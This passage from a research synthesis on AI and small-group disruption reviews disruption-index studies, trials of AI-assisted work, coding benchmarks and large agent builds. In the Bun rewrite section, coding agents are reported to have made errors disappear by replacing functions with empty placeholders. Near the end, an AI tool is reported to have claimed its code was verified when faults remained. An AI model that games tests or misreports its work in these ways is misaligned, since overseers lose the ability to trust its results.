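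In two of the cases, someone then made it possible for others to use the technique without building the software themselves. FakeApp did this for face-swapping, and the publication of Mirai's code did it for attacks using household devices. Each time, people who could not have built the original, or had not bothered to, began using it within weeks. Some of these newcomers carried out the attack on Dyn, which affected far more people than anything Mirai's creators had done with it.

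These cases are probably the nearest equivalents before generative AI to giving a million people a skill that only 10,000 had. They support the threshold argument as it applies to harmful software that copies a known design, but they are poor evidence about new designs because the newcomers didn't have to invent anything. People running rival versions of Mirai also had to compete for the same poorly secured devices.

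### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

People remember these projects because most of them worked. Nobody counted the attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The same five famous disruptions could have come from 5,000 serious attempts, a success rate of one in 1,000, or from five million, a rate of one in a million.

Choosing cases by their fame also makes building look easier than it was. Programs abandoned half-finished don't become famous, so every software project on the list got built. The list doesn't show how many people in 1998 had Fanning's idea but couldn't program. If there were thousands of them, coding agents could make a much bigger difference than the five cases suggest.

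Most famous software disruptions began with small groups, which is unsurprising because nearly everything begins that way. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reports that teams of one to ten people account for 98% of scientific articles, 99% of patents and 99% of software repositories in its data. A list of failed software projects would also consist mostly of work by small groups.

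### Counting millions of projects

Large datasets avoid the bias towards famous cases by including the obscure ones. Wu and colleagues published this study after the 2017 preprint described earlier, and it covers more than 65 million works. About 42 million are papers, 5 million are American patents and 16 million are software projects on GitHub. They ranked these by the disruption index described earlier. Suppose that 30 later papers cite a paper and none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. Then the paper scores

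D = (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60) = 0.2,

which makes it mildly disruptive.

Among papers by solo authors, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. The 72% advantage mentioned earlier compares that 8.6% with the 5% expected if team size made no difference. Disruption still declined with team size when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, which suggests that the pattern is not just due to original people preferring to work alone. Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions, perhaps because the database leaves out conference papers, the usual way to publish in those fields. Small teams also tended to build on older and less popular work, which helps explain why their papers won recognition late.

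Software matters most for the question of what small groups can do with coding agents, but it has the most limited data. Because programs don't have reference lists, Wu and colleagues treated one project as citing another if one of its core members had copied the other's code while working on it. This left 26,900 of 16 million repositories, or about one in 600. The small number suggests that programmers rarely build on a typical project, but the rule also misses any program that people use without copying its code. Napster and the clinic app could both have an effect even if no other project copied their code.

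### The dispute over team size

Critics think that the small-team advantage comes from the length of reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example above had also cited a famous paper. Five of the 30 later papers counted as citing only the original work also cite the famous paper, as do 100 papers that were not counted before. The three numbers become 25, 15 and 160, and D falls from 0.2 to 10/200 = 0.05, even though the research and the number of later papers citing it are the same.

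Reference lists have become much longer. The average article in the journal *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025). Teams grew over the same decades, so large teams could score lower on the disruption index only because more of their papers are recent.

To isolate the effect of reference lists, Petersen and colleagues compared print articles in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, with its longer, online-only articles. The two kinds were otherwise similar, but the online-only articles averaged 57 references and the print articles 41. The online-only articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

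Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the numbers of references and citations. Large teams were now slightly more disruptive than small ones, but teams of 2 and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores are spread), a gap they call the level of noise. This is better evidence that team size hardly matters than that large teams are more disruptive.

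In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original study, which Wu had led. Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from the first five years after publication, which Lin, Li and Wu argued was too short for work that takes a long time to win recognition. Using the same kind of model, they too found that larger teams were more disruptive over five years, but the relationship reversed with a window of about ten years or more. It reversed even for a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005, so the difference is unlikely to come from comparing papers of different ages.

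Each side had therefore made choices that favoured its own conclusion, whether or not it meant to. To address this, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the disputed choices, such as the citation window, the version of the index and the adjustment for citations, on the same set of papers. As team size increased, disruption fell by a statistically significant amount in 222 of the 320 resulting models (69%) and rose by a statistically significant amount in 38.

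They then discarded the choices they thought hardest to justify, such as the five-year window and any model that did not compare authors with themselves. Of the 60 models that remained, 58 showed a significant fall in score as teams grew. The average fall was only 0.0091 standard deviations per additional member. Who is on the team makes much more difference than how many people are on it. Going from two authors to seven lowers the score by about 5% of a standard deviation, while the difference between a highly disruptive author and the median author is about 30% of a standard deviation.

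Their sample was narrow, with 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in the natural sciences and medicine. They also assumed that the index measures disruption, and the next round, in October 2026, was about that assumption.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo papers. This turned the small-team advantage into a disadvantage. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long list no longer automatically lowers the score. On this index, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

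The new index was tested on Nobel Prize papers and other recognized breakthroughs. Given one breakthrough and one ordinary paper chosen at random, it ranked the breakthrough higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list of breakthroughs. The old index did so 26% to 79% of the time, and on two of the six lists it did worse than chance.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied in the same month that this is the wrong test, because a breakthrough can also build on earlier work. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, made in sodium soon after another team made one in rubidium. The paper contributed to a Nobel Prize but extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one.

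The new index tends to give famous papers high scores whether or not they displaced anything, because most of their references are much less famous. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 300, and everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Then 700 later papers cite the paper without the reference and 300 cite both, so the score is 0.4 even though nobody cites the reference without the newer paper. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never produce a negative score. Prize-winning papers are usually famous, so this bias weakens the prize test considerably.

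Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that larger teams' papers were more likely to score in the bottom 5% of the old index. This is evidence that large teams develop existing work, but the comparison leaves out the top of the index, where small teams are supposed to excel, so it doesn't confirm the original claim. Huang and Xie find that the old index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend among teams of the same size. Both papers are preprints and their samples differ, so the dispute is still open.

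### What the index leaves out

Resolving this dispute in favor of either side wouldn't show that small groups cause sudden disruptions. Small teams may have no advantage at all if the critics are right, and even if the defenders are right, the advantage takes a decade or more to appear, which gives institutions plenty of time to adjust.

The index also does not measure any effect other than citations. Morris's worm, for example, disrupted research across the United States, but it was not a paper, a patent or a project that other programmers wanted to build on.

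Finally, the datasets cover events that are much more common than sudden disruptions. Wu and colleagues scored about 24 million papers for their main comparison, so the "most disruptive 5%" contains about 1.2 million papers. The five software cases span 31 years, and only three of them clearly meet the definition of a sudden disruption. A small difference in how often solo authors write one of those 1.2 million papers is a poor guide to how often someone will do what Morris did.

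## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Researchers running a randomized trial recruit people before anyone knows who will succeed, so they can count the failures that famous cases leave out. Trials can test the claim that AI lets one person do work that used to take several, and the separate claim that it lets untrained people do work that used to require training. So far, trials support the first claim for some short tasks, and results on the second are mixed.

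### Experienced programmers

The first trials of AI coding tools showed large productivity gains. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained more. These trials took place in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024), so they tested autocomplete rather than agents.

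METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a more realistic trial and got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

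METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The result was +19%, which means that a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

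The developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust founders' claims about how much faster AI made them. The slowdown is weaker evidence about small groups. These developers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet strict coding standards, while someone starting a new app has no existing code to fit in with. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could still save time in other settings, and that later models could save time even in this one.

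METR started a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had become popular. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Both groups of developers seem to have saved time with AI, but neither result rules out a slowdown.

| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
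|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | 4,867 | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 26% more tasks completed | 6% to 46% more (calculated from the standard error) |
| METR's first trial | 16 | Mostly Cursor with Claude, February–June 2025 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | 10 | Tools available from August 2025 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
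| METR's follow-up, new developers | 47 | Tools available from August 2025 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, so the study probably lost the people who expected to gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

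An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, METR would measure a saving of 5%. Over all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19.

Two smaller problems were that one developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI, and that others could not say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably saved these developers time, and that the true saving is probably larger than the measured one.

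A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. It estimates a speedup of 20% under assumptions deliberately tilted towards a large benefit. If that means a fifth less time per task, four programmers could do the work of five, but one person couldn't replace a team. The true speedup could be larger, because nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the tasks that developers held back. Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains in the amount of code that programmers write in their ordinary work, where no one tells them to work without AI.

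Comparing times also leaves out tasks that people would never have attempted without AI. Some developers told METR that they now took on different kinds of work. For small groups this may matter more than speed, because a nurse who can't program wouldn't build an app at all without AI.

### One person with AI compared with two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes the most direct test of whether AI can replace a colleague. Between May and July 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, the participants developed ideas for real needs in their own business units, such as a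 new product or new packaging. Experts then rated the written proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI (95% interval 0.01 to 0.48, calculated, like those below, from the standard errors). Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher than the same baseline (0.17 to 0.58), so one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher (0.15 to 0.63), only slightly higher than individuals with AI.

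AI also made up for some lack of experience. Participants who rarely worked on new products in their jobs scored about as high when working alone with AI as pairs that included someone who did such work regularly. Without AI, commercial staff tended to propose commercial ideas and researchers technical ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

But participants only had to write a proposal, not make or sell the product. Individuals with AI also wrote about 890 words on average, compared with 380 for those without it, and the judges may have mistaken some of the extra detail for quality.

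The participants with AI were also worse at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone had to write down five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. The participants with AI still did better overall because their ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI's tendency to agree with its users may have weakened their judgment, or that people think less carefully about ideas they didn't fully work out themselves.

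### Business advice in Kenya

Poor judgment does more harm when people act on the AI's suggestions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned some owners to receive a GPT-4 assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp, and the others to receive a written business guide. They then compared the businesses' revenues and profits.

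The assistant had no detectable effect on average, but results differed sharply between two groups. In the published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The gap between the groups was more than 0.20 standard deviations. If the groups were the same size and started with the same revenue, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain, which the normal ups and downs of small businesses could easily hide.

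The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners followed. For example, an assistant might suggest both lowering prices and improving the product when only one of these makes sense for a particular shop.

This is the reverse of the company trials, in which less experienced programmers gained more than experienced ones. The difference may arise because a junior programmer at Microsoft has a manager who sets the task and colleagues who can reject bad code, while a shopkeeper has neither. People who build an app on their own are more like the shopkeeper, so the Kenyan result may be more relevant to what happens when AI lets newcomers start projects. If so, many of the new projects would be poor, as in the pessimistic version of the threshold argument, but people with good judgment would get more out of AI.

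### Can people who don't program build software?

Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a trial with 6,806 employees of an IT services company based in India. Of these, 2,556 work in departments such as sales and marketing and don't normally write code. The other 4,250 are developers and technical experts. On one day in August 2026, participants had seven hours to complete 14 programming tasks that involved adding features to a document-management program. Hidden tests scored their code. The researchers gave some participants Copilot with a small Claude model, and others Copilot with a choice of that model and two more powerful ones. They assigned only developers and experts to the group without AI.

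The researchers thought it would be unfair and demotivating to make people who can't program attempt the tasks without AI, so they will count these people's score without AI as zero. That is probably close to their true score, but the measured benefit will include anything the AI could have done without them. To separate out what the AI could do alone, the researchers also had the models attempt every task without people, and they removed any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt using the written instructions.

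For small groups, the most interesting comparison will be between non-programmers with AI and professional developers without it. It won't be purely randomized, because the professionals differ in many other ways, but it will show how much of the gap AI can close on the same tasks. The registry entry doesn't list any results yet. Even if the non-programmers do well, the trial won't show whether a salesperson could build a whole product, because the participants added features to a program that professionals had already designed.

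The finished studies of beginners are much weaker. *Code for All* (2026), an account of a vibe-coding competition, describes a team with no coding experience that built a working web app. This shows that complete beginners can build simple software, but there was no comparison group. The team's app also resembled an example from the competition's training workshop, so it's unclear how they would have done with a less familiar idea.

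In a pilot in *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 junior students built websites with a coding agent. Their websites were better than those that agents built alone, so the students contributed something, but the sample is too small to establish how much.

Somebody usually has to fix or extend a working program later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares computer science students who used a coding agent with others who used a chatbot. The 59 students had an average of about five years' coding experience. Those with the agent got more done at first, but they understood their code less well and had more trouble adding to it. On the first task they needed about half as many messages to the AI as the chatbot users (5.8 on average, compared with 11.6), but they needed more when they had to extend the program (6.8 compared with 4.7).

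Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial, also found that AI users learned less. In the trial, 52 mostly junior developers used an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) to solve two problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Those with the assistant took about 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the AI users scored about 50%. The others scored 65% according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, or 67% according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

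Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. The Decoder reports that those who left all the work to it finished in 19.5 minutes but scored only 39%. Those who let it write the code and then asked questions about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. However, participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

Not understanding the code is a serious problem for a small group that wants to run a product for years, but it matters much less to a fraudster who needs a fake website for a week.

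### Novices in a laboratory

AI models can answer many written questions about biology better than experts can, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. But laboratory work also requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of 153 novices in a physical laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

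About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at the separate tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around this estimate includes the possibility that AI had no effect. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, which is another reason for caution.

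The result fits the history of Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and plenty of money but still could not make what it wanted. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, which could provide a larger benefit than the small one Hong and colleagues may have seen.

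### Set tasks, short trials and exceptional users

Most trials don't test how well people find something worth building or win users for it, because researchers usually choose the work and stop measuring when it is done. The tasks in Anthropic's trial took less than half an hour, and Procter & Gamble's workshop lasted a day. The Kenyan trial, unusually, lasted five months and measured sales to real customers.

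The AI tools also become outdated faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan and Procter & Gamble trials used versions of GPT-4 that could not carry out a long software project on their own. METR's follow-up was much more recent, but by then the developers were so used to AI that many refused to work without it. METR expects such refusals to become more common as the models improve, and it is considering shorter trials with better pay.

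Averages can hide the exceptional results that matter most for sudden disruption. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI matched pairs without it on average. Among individuals without AI, 5.8% wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of pairs without AI, about 7.7% of individuals with AI and about 15% of pairs with AI. Relative to individuals without AI, the increase for individuals with AI could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 8), while the increase for pairs with AI probably isn't (a rise of 2 to 16 points). This suggests that a second person may still be useful for exceptional work even when AI makes that person unnecessary for average work. But the numbers are small, and the trial didn't show a clear difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it.

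*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports more encouraging results for small groups from a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the startups how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Compared with the others, these startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They did not want more staff than the others, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

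The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a few very successful firms may account for much of the 1.9-fold difference. *The Mapping Problem*, a newsletter post about the trial, reports that founders with a technical background gained no more than those without one, and that both groups received the same AI credits, tools and technical training, worth $25,000 excluding the weekly classes. The trial therefore measured the benefit of knowing where to use AI, and it doesn't show how the startups would have done without AI.

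Ordinary trials are too small to study people much rarer than the top tenth. If one person in 1,000 could use AI to do something disruptive, a trial that gave AI to 77 people would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one. The Indian trial is large enough to include several, but they would have spent the day adding features to a document-management program, and they could not have scored above the maximum.

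## Test builds: what agents can make, how fast and at what cost

Most programmers in the trials added to existing software. Test builds show whether a coding agent can make a whole product, and they usually record what the agent's work cost. Researchers have given agents standard projects to complete without help, and a few experienced engineers have published accounts of much larger builds that they supervised.

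### Small web applications

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* is a benchmark, or standard test, in which an AI model builds web applications from plain-language descriptions of less than a page. The projects include a habit tracker, a service for reserving parking spaces and a tool for approving a company's purchases. The model has up to 5 hours or 1,000 turns for each project and can edit files, run commands and test its work in a browser.

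A second AI agent then tests the finished application by using it as a customer would. One test might be to create an account, write a post and comment on it. A test has about ten steps on average, and the application passes if at least 90% of them work. An application's score is the share of tests it passes, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications. The table shows some of the scores as of October 7, 2026.

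| Model | Score | Model cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.4% | $31.25 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 | 37 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.4% | $6.07 | 35 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | $38.51 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.7% | $0.41 | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | $1.53 | 31 minutes |

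GPT-5.3-Codex still had the best score in March, when *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models. The top models now differ much more in cost than in score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 76 times as much per application as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but scores less than 8 points higher. Vals AI spends another $10 to $20 testing each application, which is at least 24 times what it costs to build one with DeepSeek.

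A score of 92% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of applications that work. If each test had an independent 92% chance of passing, an application with ten tests would pass all of them only 43% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because failures cluster in the worst applications, but Vals AI says that no model consistently passes every test. In March, the five best models averaged about 56%, yet only 8.8% of their applications had a perfect score and 12.8% scored zero.

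A similar benchmark, *Vibench*, counts only applications that are fully correct on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 46%. Seven of the nine models did worse at adding features to their own code than to a stable program supplied by the researchers. Mistakes in the first version evidently make a product harder to improve.

The automatic scoring in Vibe Code Bench is fairly good but not exact. Tran and colleagues had people repeat the tests on 18 applications. The AI evaluator agreed with them on 86% of the steps, while the people agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little, especially as each March score had a standard error of up to 5 points.

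The benchmark also makes the work easier than it would be for a real user. It supplies a working database, test versions of payment and email services, and instructions on which programming tools to use. Nobody checks whether the applications are secure or whether another programmer could understand the code. Connecting the supplied services still caused trouble. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on applications that needed neither email nor payments and 30% on the seven that needed both.

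### Business systems and freelance work

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark, in which the main difficulty is connecting components. Agents have to build software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs that businesses use over the internet, usually by subscription. The researchers chose 30 existing open-source products and wrote a specification for each, averaging 4,363 lines. An agent must build and start a working equivalent without human help. Together, the products use eight programming languages and six kinds of database.

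The best result was 20.7%, from Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In OpenHands, the agent program that Vibe Code Bench also uses, the same model scored 18% on these systems and 71% on the small web applications.

Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of two agents' work to find where it failed. In 63.5% of them, the software never ran stably. In another 32.1%, it opened but was missing important parts of its structure. Only 3.8% got far enough for the main problem to be errors in business rules, such as how to handle an order. Some agents also stopped too soon. GPT-5.4, for example, took an average of 36 steps and about seven minutes on systems that would normally take a team months.

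These low scores may understate what a small group could do. The evaluation runs the tests in order and skips any that depend on a failed one, so a single fault at start-up can block most of them. An engineer might fix that fault in ten minutes and find that much of the system works. The models tested are also from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones would probably do better, judging by how much scores on Vibe Code Bench have risen.

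A small group might want to make more than software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects in fields including architecture, video animation, data analysis and programming. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, it contains 240 projects that represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the paid professional's.

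The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some of the improvement may be due to the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety also upgraded.

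An agent that fails this test may still save a professional many hours, because work that is 90% finished counts as a failure. But the client has already decided what to make. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

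### How long a task agents can finish

Time horizons put tasks of different lengths on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks that human experts have also done. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

share completed = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

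where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) calculate in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the horizon at 50% success has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 102 to 154), or sevenfold a year. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes. The longest estimate is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. The same model's horizon at 80% success is 3.1 hours.

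These two numbers give *k* ≈ 0.8, so the model should complete about 91% of one-hour tasks. If the curve also holds for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about three minutes or less. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand over a day's work without checking the result.

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks to measure them. Suppose a test set had only five tasks that take a person more than 16 hours. One lucky success would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could move its estimated horizon by many hours. A model that completes nearly every task in the set would have similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

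For shorter tasks, the estimates have held up fairly well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones. But the series stops with models released in April 2026, so it has no estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Four documented builds

The best-documented large build is a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to convert 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rejects many common memory errors before a program can run. He had written Bun's first version alone over a year, without AI.

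He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth corrected them. Once all the files were written, the agents had to fix about 16,000 errors before they could run the program. They then worked through Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

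Sumner had to step in repeatedly. Some agents undid each other's work. Others got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject these. After 11 days the whole test suite passed on all six types of computer system that Bun supports, and he had not removed or skipped any tests. The tests still missed 19 faults, which the Bun team has since fixed.

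The models' work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If each engineer cost $250,000 a year, the AI cut the cost to less than a quarter and the time to about a thirtieth. The time saved may matter more to a small group than the money, since few groups can stop all other work on a product for a year.

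Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. Using the public code history, kiriz counted 1,009,257 lines of Rust and 6,755 saved changes over ten days, very close to Sumner's own figures (*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*). Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it already contained the new version of Bun. Neither checked the cost or looked for more faults. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released, so an outside group could not have done the same thing at the time.

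In February 2026 another Anthropic employee, Nicholas Carlini, reported that 16 copies of Claude had written a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The agents had existing test suites and could compare their results with GCC, a long-established compiler. Their compiler could build a version of the Linux operating system, but it needed GCC for one step, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Carlini found that adding a feature often broke an existing one.

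That month an engineer at the web-services company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites. Cloudflare reported that the work took about a week and $1,100 in model charges, and that the copy covered 94% of the functions in the current version of Next.js. Many of Cloudflare's tests came from Next.js itself. Vercel, which develops Next.js and competes with Cloudflare, had a strong motive to look for flaws. It soon reported seven security flaws that Cloudflare's tests had missed, two of them critical.

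The Craft suite is the largest of the four builds and the least finished. It has 12 applications modelled on products such as Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted 2,633,601 lines of code after 12 days of public work. At least 61% of the saved changes listed an AI system as co-author. The suite's own plans list nine applications as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and put the typical application at 50% ready for real work. Its completeness and reliability remain unverified. The suite may not count as the work of a small group, because 876 people outside the project proposed changes.

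| Build | People | Days | Model cost | Lines | Existing tests or specification | Remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | One supervising engineer | 11 | About $165,000 | About 1 million added | The original code and its full test suite | 19 known new faults, since fixed |
| C compiler | One researcher | About 14 | About $20,000 | About 100,000 | Compiler test suites, and GCC for comparison | Slow output; still needs GCC for one step |
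| Next.js copy | One engineer | About 7 | About $1,100 | Unclear | Public documentation and many of the original tests | About 6% of functions missing; seven security flaws reported |
| Craft suite | Core team unclear; many outside contributors | 12 | Unknown | 2,633,601 | The commercial products it imitates | All applications at an early stage; reliability unverified |

Line count is a poor measure of what each project achieved. In July, Sumner counted about 780,000 lines of Rust in the new Bun, roughly one and a half times the old total, although it does much the same work. The Craft suite has more code than the other three builds combined, but it is the only one that nobody has shown to work well.

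### Copies and originals

All four builds copy something that already existed, so the builders don't have to decide what the product should do. An agent can also check its own work by comparing it with the original or running the original's tests. It can then try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work, with little need for a person to judge each one.

A specification alone seems to help much less. The SaaSBench agents had thousands of lines of instructions but couldn't see the final tests, and they mostly failed. Sumner's agents, which had the original code and the tests, succeeded. But Sumner also had a stronger model, far more money and 11 days of expert supervision, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the tests contributed.

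Even good tests check only what someone thought to include. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervising an agent noticed that a calculation made no physical sense, even though it had passed the numerical tests. Someone without training in physics would probably have accepted it.

The builders were also experts who chose what to publish, so we can't estimate the success rate from their accounts, or from the famous cases before generative AI. Two of the four accounts come from employees of Anthropic, which sells the model they used. Malo and colleagues selected the Craft suite for their study because it was unusually fast and visible.

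Original products with comparable records are much harder to find. One example is a database application made with Google AI Studio, which turns descriptions into software. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how researchers tested the application, described its faults to the AI in a language other than English, and repeated this until they were satisfied. They found mistakes in both the overall design and the details, even though the tool reported after every round that it had verified its code.

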